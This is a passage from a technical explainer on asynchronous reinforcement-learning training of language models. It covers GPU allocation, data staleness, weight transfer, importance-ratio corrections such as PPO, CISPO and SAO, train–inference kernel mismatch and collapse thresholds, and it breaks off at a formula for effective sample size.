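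| GPUs generating | GPUs training | Generation | Training | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 90 min | 30 min | 90 min |
| 48 | 16 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 56 | 8 | 51 min | 120 min | 120 min |

The best split is 1.75 times as fast as the synchronous run, and the worst one here is slower than the synchronous run. The speedup also depends on the baseline's layout. If the synchronous run also used separate groups of 48 and 16 GPUs, which took turns, its step would last 120 + 60 = 180 minutes, and the same asynchronous run would be 3 times as fast as its baseline.

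Lu and colleagues express the gain as a bound. For $N$ samples on $K$ workers, with mean generation time $\mu_g$, mean training time $\mu_t$ and longest generation time $L_{\max}$, and with the best split in the asynchronous case,

$$T_{\text{sync}}\le\frac{N}{K}(\mu_g+\mu_t)+L_{\max},\qquad T_{\text{async}}\le\frac{N}{K}(\mu_g+\mu_t)+\frac{L_{\max}}{\alpha+1}$$

The work term is the same in both bounds, and only the wait for the longest sample shrinks. If the work takes 60 minutes and the longest sample 45, the synchronous bound is 105 minutes. The asynchronous bound is 82.5 minutes for $\alpha=1$, 75 for $\alpha=2$ and 71 for $\alpha=3$, so each extra version of staleness reduces the bound by less. Both formulas give upper limits, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee a shorter time. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that asynchrony is inherently more efficient, although Lu and colleagues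 present it as a proof.

Their measurements show the same diminishing returns. With a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on 40 GPUs, 24 for training and 16 for generation, throughput was 28% higher than with synchronous training at a limit of 1 and 64% higher at a limit of 2. Raising the limit further gave no additional gain. Gao and colleagues likewise found that raising RollArt's limit from 1 to as much as 6 shortened steps by a factor of at most 1.22.

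If the buffer is often empty during a run, generation is the slower side and needs more GPUs, and if it is often full, training is slower and needs more. The right split of GPUs shifts over the run as trajectories get longer or shorter. In RollArt's production run, where the trainer was often idle, Gao and colleagues adjusted the ratio of training to generation GPUs and tuned the prefix cache. Together these changes made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast.

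### How old the data gets

Little's law, which gave the number of sandboxes a run needs, also gives the average age of its data. Let $L$ be the number of trajectories that are in flight or waiting in the buffer, and $B$ the number in a batch. Each step removes $B$ of them, so a trajectory spends $L/B$ steps between its start and its use in training. With one new version of the weights per step,

$$\text{mean staleness}\approx\frac{L}{B}$$

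The run in the previous section kept 1,536 trajectories in flight and trained on 2,048 per step. If another 512 wait in the buffer, the mean staleness is (1,536 + 512)/2,048 = 1 weight update. If the batch size were 512 and the numbers in flight and waiting stayed the same, the mean staleness would be 4 updates. The data would be no older in minutes, but the weights would change four times as often.

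The estimate assumes a steady state in which the system discards nothing. It counts only the versions that the servers receive, so if the trainer splits each batch into 16 mini-batches and updates after each, a staleness of 1 means 16 updates.

Long trajectories are much staler than average. With 1,536 trajectories in flight, a batch size of 512 and an empty buffer, mean staleness is 3 versions, but a trajectory that takes five times as long as the average is about 15 versions old when it finishes. A staleness limit well above the mean can therefore still exclude the longest trajectories.

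Updating the model's weights in the middle of a trajectory reduces the average staleness of the trajectory's tokens. The first tokens come from the oldest weights and the last from the newest, so if the model generates tokens at a steady rate, the average token is only half as stale as the first when the trajectory finishes. Time in the buffer adds the same staleness whether or not the weights change mid-trajectory. The harm from a given amount of staleness depends partly on the loss function, which can count older tokens less.

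### From AReaL to coexisting policy versions

Asynchronous training is older than language-model agents. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, ran 57,200 rollout workers for ten months, according to *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to training language models from human feedback. AReaL, a 2025 system from Ant Group, interrupts trajectories to load new weights and then continues them. It has become a standard baseline for newer systems.

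| System | Model and task | GPUs | Baseline | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLL Flash | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 128 | Plain synchronous | 2.13 with long answers; 2.24 with short ones |
| ROLL Flash | Agent tasks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text game); software engineering | Same as baseline | Synchronous | 2.72; 1.81 |
| Laminar | Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, mathematics | Up to 1,024 | Synchronous; one step behind; AReaL | 2.56; 1.98; 1.39 (averages) |
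| DORA | Qwen2.5-32B, open-source benchmarks | 128 | Synchronous; updates in mid-trajectory | 2.12; 1.11 |
| RollArt | Qwen3-32B, five kinds of agent task | 128 | Improved synchronous; one step behind; AReaL | 2.05; 1.35; 1.31 |

The RollArt figures compare step times, while the mathematics and DORA rows compare throughput. The baselines also differ. ROLL Flash's plain synchronous baseline lacks the system's improved rollout scheduling, so part of the gain on mathematics comes from scheduling rather than asynchrony. RollArt's synchronous baseline already includes such improvements.

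In Laminar, a system by Sheng and colleagues, each server finishes its own batch with the weights it has and then fetches the newest version. Most asynchronous systems instead send new weights to all servers at the same moment, which Sheng and colleagues argue forces trajectories of very different lengths onto one schedule. Laminar has no preset staleness limit because staleness is determined by how long trajectories take. In their tests, staleness never exceeded 4.

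A server with only a few long trajectories left would waste its capacity and stay on old weights. Every few seconds, Laminar looks for such servers and moves their trajectories onto fewer servers with the same version of the weights. This hardly slows the trajectories, because each decoding step takes a GPU about as long for a larger batch as for a small one. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, the moves raised generation throughput by 26%.

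Laminar's advantage over the synchronous baseline grew with cluster size. The batch stayed at 8,192 trajectories, so in larger clusters the baseline had fewer trajectories per GPU and more idle time. Laminar's largest speedup over the baseline was 5.49x.

Asynchronous training can raise throughput without ensuring that a model reaches a given quality sooner. When Sheng and colleagues measured how quickly the reward rose on mathematics, the best baseline was the synchronous one. Laminar improved 1.77 times as fast as that baseline with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times as fast with the 32-billion one, but slower learning cancelled the other asynchronous systems' speed advantage. On agent tasks, however, Gao and colleagues found that an asynchronous run that was one step behind reached a target score 1.52 times as fast as an improved synchronous run. The two studies used different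 models, tasks and settings.

**DORA** (Hu and colleagues) runs several policy versions at once. A long trajectory finishes under the version it started with, on GPUs that still hold those weights, while other GPUs start new trajectories with the latest version. As the old version's trajectories finish, a central program moves the remaining ones onto fewer GPUs and loads the new weights onto the freed GPUs. It can also move the KV caches, which remain valid because the weights are the same. The system limits the number of versions and retires the oldest only after all its trajectories have reached the trainer.

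The moves are essential, because without them coexisting versions made rollout on a 560-billion-parameter model take 2.30 times as long as in the synchronous system. Transferring caches instead of rebuilding them helped less, cutting rollout time for the 32-billion-parameter model from 183 seconds to 166. In a 100-step comparison, rewards under DORA stayed close to those of the synchronous run. Two alternatives, running one step behind and updating weights mid-trajectory, ended with lower rewards.

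DORA was 1.11 times as fast as Hu and colleagues' own implementation of mid-trajectory updates and 1.76 times as fast as the same design in Slime, an open-source library. Their implementation was therefore about 1.6 times as fast as Slime's, so two implementations of the same design can differ more in speed than two different designs.

In production, Hu and colleagues trained the 560-billion-parameter model on 4,096 accelerators. Compared with the company's synchronous system, rollouts were 3.6 times as fast on reasoning tasks and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. These figures cover only the rollout. If rollout had taken 50–80% of each step and nothing else had changed, a 6.2-fold rollout speedup would make the whole step 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast.

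Gao and colleagues compared RollArt with baselines that were all re-implemented in RollArt's own code, which removes the problem of unequal software, but the hardware still differed. The baselines ran on 128 H800s, while RollArt ran on 96 H800s and 32 cheaper H20s, at about 83% of the baselines' hourly cost. RollArt also sent each kind of task to the chip that suited it.

This matching probably explains most of RollArt's lead over AReaL. Across three model sizes, RollArt's throughput was 1.22 to 1.36 times AReaL's, about the same gain as matching alone gave over using only H800s. Overlapping generation with training by one step gave 1.31 to 1.47 times the throughput of the improved synchronous system, and AReaL's more flexible scheme added only another 3–6%.

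RollArt's week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs had only one failure. The run had no baseline at that scale, so it is better evidence of reliability than of speed.

### When short trajectories finish first

A trainer that uses trajectories in the order they finish gets a distorted sequence of tasks. Suppose 600 agents run at once, and half of the tasks take 5 minutes while the other half take 55. Only short trajectories finish in the first 55 minutes. Each freed slot draws a new task, which is long half of the time, so long trajectories gradually fill the slots. About 600 short trajectories have finished by minute 50, and 300 long ones finish together at minute 55. With a batch of 100, the policy makes about six updates on short tasks alone, then three almost entirely on long ones.

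If every trajectory eventually reaches the trainer, the bias affects only the order of the data, not the overall mix. Discarding stale trajectories makes the bias permanent, because the long ones are the stalest. The order matters even when nothing is discarded. MiniMax's *Forge*, an account of the Chinese company's agent training system, reports the same pattern of short, easy tasks early and clusters of hard ones later, and attributes unstable gradients to it.

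Forge limits the problem with a sliding window over the queue of trajectories, which is ordered by start time. If $N$ trajectories are in flight, the trainer may take finished ones only from the first $W$ places, for example $W=0.3N$. The window moves forward only when the trainer has taken the trajectory at the head of the queue.

With ten trajectories and $W=3$, the trainer can initially choose among the first three. Suppose the second and third finish quickly while the first is slow. The trainer takes those two and then has to wait for the first, even if the other seven have all finished. Once it has taken the first, the window moves on to the fourth, fifth and sixth. In general, at most $W-1$ later trajectories can overtake a slow one. With $W=1$ the trainer takes trajectories in strict order, and with $W=N$ it can take whatever is ready.

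The protection makes the trainer wait. In the example with 600 agents, a window of 180 contains about 90 short trajectories, so the trainer can't fill a batch of 100 until the first long trajectories finish at minute 55. Trajectories that finish outside the window also grow staler while they wait. MiniMax gives 0.3 only as an example and doesn't report how other window sizes performed, so the best value for a given mix of tasks is still unknown.

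The first version of Forge handled contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), published on 4 December, describes its successor, which was used to train MiniMax M4. The new version extends reinforcement learning to a model of about 3 trillion parameters, a context of a million tokens and a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Longer contexts allow a wider range of trajectory lengths, which can worsen both the idle time and the ordering problem.

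### Moving the weights

At this size, sending new weights to the servers becomes a serious task. According to MiniMax, M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. In 16-bit form, the full set would occupy about 5.5 terabytes, 90 times as much as Qwen3-32B. A training step can change any of the parameters, so sending only the 66 billion that one token uses would not be enough.

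The simplest way to update the generation servers is to send them all of the model's weights. Hugging Face estimates that a direct transfer between GPUs in a fast cluster takes about 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for a model with around 7 billion parameters. Transfers between clusters take much longer. In RollArt, the transfer took 157 seconds for Qwen3-32B, but the servers kept generating with the old weights for most of that time, so it added only about 10 seconds of delay. Overlapping the transfer with generation made whole steps 1.10 to 1.16 times as fast as they were with direct transfers across the slow link between clusters.

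The time hidden by the overlap still adds to staleness. If a step lasts ten minutes, weights that arrive 157 seconds late make the data about a quarter of a version older.

Laminar keeps a copy of the latest weights in the main memory of every generation machine. The trainer sends each update to one of these machines and resumes work after a delay of 1.4 seconds for a 72-billion-parameter model. That machine passes the weights along a chain in small pieces, and each machine forwards one piece while it receives the next. The weights reached 127 other machines in under 1.6 seconds. A server can then load them from its own machine whenever it finishes a batch.

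The trainer can shrink the transfer by sending only the values that changed, because most weights barely move in one step. Trainers commonly keep the weights in 32-bit precision and send the servers a copy rounded to 16 bits, so a small update often leaves the 16-bit value the same. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If every weight is around 0.02 and moves by 0.000001 in a step, only about one in 120 of the 16-bit values changes.

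For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 270 million changed values. At two bytes per value and four for its position, the update takes 1.6 gigabytes instead of more than 60, and the servers end up with exactly the same weights. Larger steps or smaller weights would change more values and reduce the saving. Each update also builds on the one before, so a server that misses one needs that update or a full copy of the weights before it can continue.

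LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called the adapter. The servers load the frozen weights once and afterwards receive only the adapter. Hugging Face estimates that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 50 megabytes, roughly 1/300 the size of the full model, and transfers in under a millisecond. Whether generation pauses or continues during the transfer therefore has little effect on throughput. However, adapters usually change the attention layers, so a trajectory that continues across an update still has an outdated KV cache.

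In exchange for this saving, the policy can change only in ways the adapter can express. Adapters are also harder to manage in mixture-of-experts models. If each expert has its own adapter, the system has to collect many small adapters from different training GPUs before sending them out. As of March 2026, several of the libraries that could train such large models could not send adapters without the rest of the model.

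## Learning from trajectories made by older weights

Stale data reflects the choices of an older policy, so a gradient computed from it points partly in the wrong direction. A small error slows learning, but a large one can grow because a bad update produces a worse policy, which then generates the next batch of data. Some runs improve for hundreds of updates before the reward abruptly collapses.

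### What an importance ratio corrects

The importance ratio, introduced earlier with PPO, corrects for changes in how often the policy makes a choice. Suppose an agent working on the date parser wrote `grep` as the first token of a command, with probability 0.30. By the time the trajectory reaches the trainer, the current weights give that token a probability of 0.39 in the same context. Its importance ratio is 0.39/0.30 = 1.3, so the token counts 1.3 times in the gradient:

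$$g=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\sum_t r_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\right]$$

The denominator of $r_t$ has to be the probability that the generation server used when it picked the token, so the server must record that probability along with the text. Recomputing it later is difficult. If the weights changed partway through a trajectory, no single version produced all its tokens, and Hou and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep a long history of old versions.

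Token-level ratios don't correct for how often the new policy reaches each situation. Suppose the old policy opened the wrong file in 90% of its attempts and the new policy does so in only 10%. The token that names the wrong file gets a ratio of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so training rightly gives that choice little weight. But each later token in those attempts has its own ratio, which is close to 1 if the policy's behaviour after opening the wrong file hasn't changed. About 90% of the training signal from later turns therefore still comes from working in a file that the new policy rarely opens.

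### Why trainers don't multiply the ratios

Multiplying the ratios along a trajectory would correct this error too:

$$r(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

The problem is that the product of the per-token ratios can become very large or very small even when the two policies are almost identical at every token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the trajectory's ratio is $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$, and if each has become 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004.

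In practice some tokens become more likely and others less. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, which corresponds to changes of about 5%. A weighted average over $N$ stale trajectories of $T$ tokens is then about as precise as an unweighted average over $Ne^{-0.0025T}$ fresh ones. At 1,000 tokens, 1,000 stale trajectories give about the same precision as 82 fresh ones. At 4,000 tokens, or 100 per turn over forty turns, it takes about 22,000 stale trajectories to match a single fresh one.

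The choice is therefore between bias and variance. Trajectory-level ratios are correct on average but far too noisy for long trajectories. Token-level ratios have little noise but leave the contexts uncorrected. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the resulting error. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the total variation distance between the two policies at token $t$ in the worst context, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next tokens. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage and $L$ is the objective that token-level ratios optimise in place of $J$, then

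$$|J-L|\le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

With 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.0001 at each, the sum is 0.1 and the bound is $0.02A_{\max}$. Increasing the distance tenfold to 0.001 raises the sum to 1 and the bound a hundredfold to $2A_{\max}$, which is too loose to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller, but this growth explains why a correction that works at low staleness can fail at high staleness.

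### What each correction does to an extreme token

Single tokens can have extreme ratios too. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.40 has a ratio of 8, and one whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05 has a ratio of 0.1. Each token contributes $w_t\hat A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$ to the gradient, and the main methods differ in the weight $w_t$ they give to tokens with extreme ratios. Without clipping, $w_t$ is the ratio $r_t$.

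PPO's clip sets $w_t$ to zero if the ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours, and otherwise leaves $w_t=r_t$. With stale data, earlier updates may have moved a token's ratio out of range before the trainer first uses that token.

Decoupled PPO, which AReaL uses, therefore measures the change from a recent version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and corrects for the older data with a separate factor:

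$$J=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_\beta}\,\min\left(u_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose the token that went from 0.05 to 0.40 already had a probability of 0.36 under the recent version. The factor in front is 7.2 and $u_t$ is 1.11, which is inside the clip's range, so the token passes with a weight of 7.2 × 1.11 = 8.

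Truncated importance sampling puts a ceiling on the weight, $w_t=\min(r_t,C)$. Many trainers apply it only to the part of the ratio that comes from differences in software and keep PPO's clip for the rest. CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which MiniMax introduced in 2025, clips the whole ratio and then treats it as a constant:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{sg}\left(\text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon_l,1+\varepsilon_h)\right)\hat A_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\right]$$

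Here sg (stop-gradient) means the trainer does not differentiate the clipped ratio. A clipped token contributes nothing to the gradient in PPO, but in CISPO it still contributes through its log-probability.

The double-sided mask in Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), the method that Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, removes extreme tokens altogether, whatever the sign of the advantage:

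$$w_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_l<r_t<1+\varepsilon_h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The following table gives $w_t$ for both extreme tokens:

| Method | Ratio 8, positive advantage | Ratio 8, negative advantage | Ratio 0.1, positive advantage | Ratio 0.1, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
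| Decoupled PPO, if the change is mostly old | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truncation of the whole ratio, $C=2$ | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CISPO, ceiling of 2 and no floor | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SAO, coding settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column shows PPO's weakness. If a token has become eight times as likely and belongs to a failed attempt, PPO pushes its probability down with eight times the normal weight. The ceilings limit that weight, and SAO's mask sets it to zero.

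SAO's mask keeps tokens with ratios from 0.2 to 4 for coding and from 0.7 to 6 for mathematics, which are wider ranges than PPO's 0.8 to 1.2. The `grep` token, with a ratio of 1.3, passes at full weight in SAO, while PPO drops it if its advantage is positive. Hou and colleagues call the mask strict, but it is strict only in that it removes tokens outside its range whatever the sign of their advantage. The mask introduces some bias, because the tokens it removes include those whose probabilities have changed the most.

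### SAO: one attempt per task

Training in groups makes stale data staler, because finished attempts age while they wait for the slowest one in their group. In the exponential model from the earlier discussion of stragglers, a group of eight attempts with mean duration $m$ takes

$$m\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac18\right)\approx2.72\,m$$

to finish. The average attempt therefore waits $1.72m$ for its slowest sibling, longer than it ran. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes this *waiting staleness* from the *generation staleness* that builds up while the model is still writing.

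SAO avoids this wait by making one attempt per prompt and taking its baseline from a value model (PPO's critic). Poor value predictions make the advantages noisy, so Hou and colleagues trained the value model on a large dataset before reinforcement learning began, then updated it twice for every policy update. They also froze its attention layers, after tracing unstable gradients to them, and trained its expert layers.

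The value model also lets different tokens in an attempt have different advantages. The usual estimator compares its prediction at each token with its prediction at the next. At the end of an agent's action, however, the next token belongs to the observation, which the model didn't write. SAO skips the observation and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next:

$$\hat A(a_i^{\text{last}})=\delta+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A(a_{i+1}^{\text{first}}),\qquad\delta=R+\gamma V(a_{i+1}^{\text{first}})-V(a_i^{\text{last}})$$

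$V$ is the predicted reward, $R$ is any reward received at that point, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how far back later prediction errors carry. Suppose the agent has just submitted a command to run the tests, and the value model predicts 0.4. The tests pass, and at the start of the next action the prediction is 0.7. With $\gamma=1$ and no immediate reward, $\delta=+0.3$, so the end of the command gets credit for the test result. The estimator doesn't need value predictions for positions inside the test output.

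With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, a surprise would reach a token 1,000 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{1000}\approx5\times10^{-23}$. SAO uses $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, so a surprise at the end still reaches the first token with about half its weight.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, software repair. Scores are percentages:

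| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | Not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

(The mathematics runs started from a fine-tuned version of the model and the coding runs from the original.)

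Standard GRPO collapsed near step 160, so its scores are the last ones from before the collapse. GRPO with the new ratio and mask remained stable, and this change accounts for 9.3 of the 13.1 points between standard GRPO and SAO on AIME 2025. Replacing groups with single attempts and a value model added the other 3.8, though SAO and the modified GRPO separated clearly only after about 400 steps. On SWE-bench Verified, that replacement added 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 tasks, which is a modest basis for choosing between the two. SAO was also used in a much larger run, the training of GLM-5.2.

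SAO needs its value model. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the AIME 2025 score fell to 79.8, slightly below the starting model's. FlashREINFORCE, however, trains on single attempts without a value model, using the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. In a controlled test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues compared 128 prompts with one attempt each against 32 prompts with four attempts each. Over 30 evaluations, the single attempts scored an average of 0.43 points higher on two mathematics competitions, which is less than the usual change between checkpoints.

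This works only if every trajectory has the same total weight in the loss. If every token has the same weight, long failures count for more than short successes. About 150 updates after the switch to equal token weights, the share of responses cut off at the length limit had risen from 18.8% to 45.3%.

### Kernel mismatch

The ratio that SAO computes has two parts, because the numerator comes from the trainer and the denominator from the generation server:

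$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{trainer}}}{\pi_\beta^{\text{server}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{trainer}}}{\pi_\beta^{\text{trainer}}}\times\frac{\pi_\beta^{\text{trainer}}}{\pi_\beta^{\text{server}}}$$

Staleness causes the first factor to differ from 1, and kernel mismatch the second.

The mismatch arises because computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Real systems usually add at higher precision, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

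The server and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they do different jobs. The server generates one token after another, while the trainer evaluates whole batches, as *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes. The server's own arithmetic can also vary with batch size. According to *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, an article from the developers of vLLM, a widely used generation server, the GPU programs for large batches divide the work among sequences, while those for small batches also divide it within a sequence.

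Such differences can ruin a run. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a test by the company Fireworks with GLM-5.2, in which the KL divergence between the server and trainer was around 0.013. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run in which the server and trainer agreed bit for bit clipped no tokens and remained stable. The mismatch varies widely between systems, and the divergence in the failed run was about 150 times what the Beam team measured just after a restart.

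The mismatch can also do harm without any extreme tokens. When tokens are sampled from $\pi_\theta$ itself, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is exactly zero, so a constant reward does not change the weights on average. When they come from a slightly different distribution, the average is not zero, and even a constant reward shifts the weights in some direction. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ryabinin, 2026) attributes most of the instability to persistent bias of this kind, which builds up from step to step, and adds a term to the gradient that cancels it. In tests with models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, on servers that used low-precision weights, this correction matched or outperformed methods based on importance ratios. For stale data, combining the correction with importance ratios worked better than using the ratios alone.

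In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also send a token to a different expert. *Routing replay* avoids this by having the trainer reuse the server's recorded choice of experts. Hu and colleagues used it in a run with Qwen3-30B-A3B at a staleness of about 8. Between updates 1,000 and 1,450, the average score on three mathematics benchmarks stayed between 63.7% and 66.8%.

### Unclipped ratios or a mask

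REINFORCE Zero, from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, removes the mismatch between kernels, then corrects staleness with unclipped ratios. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that ratios can control the effect of older weights because it changes smoothly from update to update, but that kernel mismatch fluctuates and persists despite them. Once the kernels agree, training no longer needs a rule for rejecting samples.

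REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. Its mathematics experiments used staleness values of 2 and 8, and it was still learning at 64 on agent tasks with tools. Training steps ran at 2.40 times the throughput of synchronous training with aligned kernels. On a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, alignment reduced rollout throughput by 8.7%. If the reduction were similar here, the asynchronous run would still be at least 2.2 times as fast as a synchronous one with ordinary kernels. In September, Ryabinin called eliminating the mismatch impractical because it would slow rollouts. The 8.7% figure, from October, weakens that objection for models that already have aligned kernels.

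These results don't necessarily contradict the case for SAO's mask, because the experiments compare different things. Hou and colleagues' standard GRPO used a recent version of the policy in the ratio's denominator, not the probability the server recorded. Their fix both changed the denominator and added the mask. Their results therefore show that the two changes together prevent collapse, but not that unclipped ratios would have failed with the recorded probability in the denominator. Their ratios also included any kernel mismatch, which makes extreme values more likely and a mask more useful. SAO's runs lasted about 1,000 steps, too short to reveal a failure that takes several thousand.

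FlashREINFORCE lies between the two. It leaves token ratios unclipped but rejects a whole trajectory if its tokens have drifted too far on average:

$$\bar D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}\right]\le\delta$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability when the server generated it, and $q_t$ is its probability now. The rule applies to the whole trajectory because masking a single token removes it from the gradient, but the tokens after it still depend on it. With $\delta=0.003$, the rule rejected only 0.13% of trajectories in one setting. In a long run with a different model and $\delta=0.005$, accuracy reached 33.7% with the rule and 30.6% without it, and the gap appeared only after several thousand updates.

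Hu and colleagues also applied the formula to each token separately, with $\delta=0.001$. This run collapsed by step 1,237, while the run that applied it to whole trajectories was stable through step 2,160. This is evidence against masking individual tokens, but not against SAO's particular mask, because the threshold was far tighter than SAO's. For example, the `grep` token, whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.39, scores about 0.018 on this measure, so FlashREINFORCE's per-token test would have masked it, while SAO keeps it.

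The rejection rule helped in FlashREINFORCE but was unnecessary in REINFORCE Zero. This may be because part of the drift it caught was kernel mismatch. Testing this would require training the same model with aligned kernels, with and without a mask, for several thousand updates. Until then, a team has good reason to use a mask or a trajectory rule if it can't align its kernels, and less need of either if it can.

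### How much staleness a run can tolerate

How well a model learns from older data depends first on how the algorithm corrects for staleness. AReaL compares ordinary and decoupled PPO on mathematics at several staleness limits. With fresh data, the model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024. With a limit of 4, it scored 23.3% with ordinary PPO and 42.2% with decoupled PPO. The scores were 35.7% and 41.0% with a limit of 8, and 35.8% and 38.7% with a limit of 16. Ordinary PPO did worse at 4 than at 8, which suggests an unstable run more than a steady loss from older data.

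The learning rate matters as much as the number of updates, because it determines how far each update moves the weights. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without any extra correction for staleness, and sent new weights to the servers every $S$ updates. Staleness therefore rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then reset. The table gives the update at which each run collapsed, which was the same for both models:

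| Updates between transfers, $S$ | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval $S$ and the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling $S$ therefore means roughly halving the learning rate. If the model then needs more updates, they can take up much of the time that asynchrony saves.

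Among unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so a run with a lower learning rate can look stable when its collapse has only been delayed. The exact agreement in the table is partly due to coarse measurement, because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a multiple of $S$. They also ran most settings only once. Four further runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S=32$, with learning rates of $8\times10^{-8}$ and below, remained stable for about 1,400 updates, so the stability boundary holds for at least that long.

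Corrections seem to move this boundary a long way. The Llama runs that collapsed with $S=8$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ had an average staleness of 3.5, so the product of average staleness and learning rate was about $1.8\times10^{-6}$. FlashREINFORCE's longest run was stable for 6,000 updates with a staleness of about 4 and a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which gives a product of up to $4\times10^{-6}$. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

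A short test can make the worse staleness setting look better. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports two runs that differed only in staleness. The run with a staleness of 1 scored around 0.30 on its evaluation benchmark. The run with a staleness of 8 peaked higher, near 0.34, but fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

Older data can slow learning even when training doesn't collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports slower early progress as the permitted staleness rises. Hu and colleagues found that even very slight staleness lowered accuracy. They compared collecting 128 new trajectories for each update with collecting 512 at once and making four updates of 128, where the last three of the four updates used trajectories from weights one to three updates old. After 800 updates on the same amount of data, average accuracy was 28.5% with the first schedule and 26.8% with the second.

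*Stable Asynchrony*, an ICML paper, reports that clipping and masking can stabilise training when the data is slightly stale but are not robust when it is very stale. Its own method, which includes a baseline designed to reduce variance on off-policy data, was stable with data 128 updates old. On a long tool-use task, it matched the performance of synchronous training in 40% of the time.

Evolution strategies do not use the policy gradient. They try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a final score of 66.4% when half the policies were up to 128 updates old, compared with 72.7% for synchronous training. The method used no importance ratios. The 6.3-point loss is larger than the title suggests, but the run did not collapse.

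### Warning signs

The spread of the importance ratios shows most directly how far the policy has moved from its data. A useful summary is the effective sample size of a batch with weights $w_i$:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

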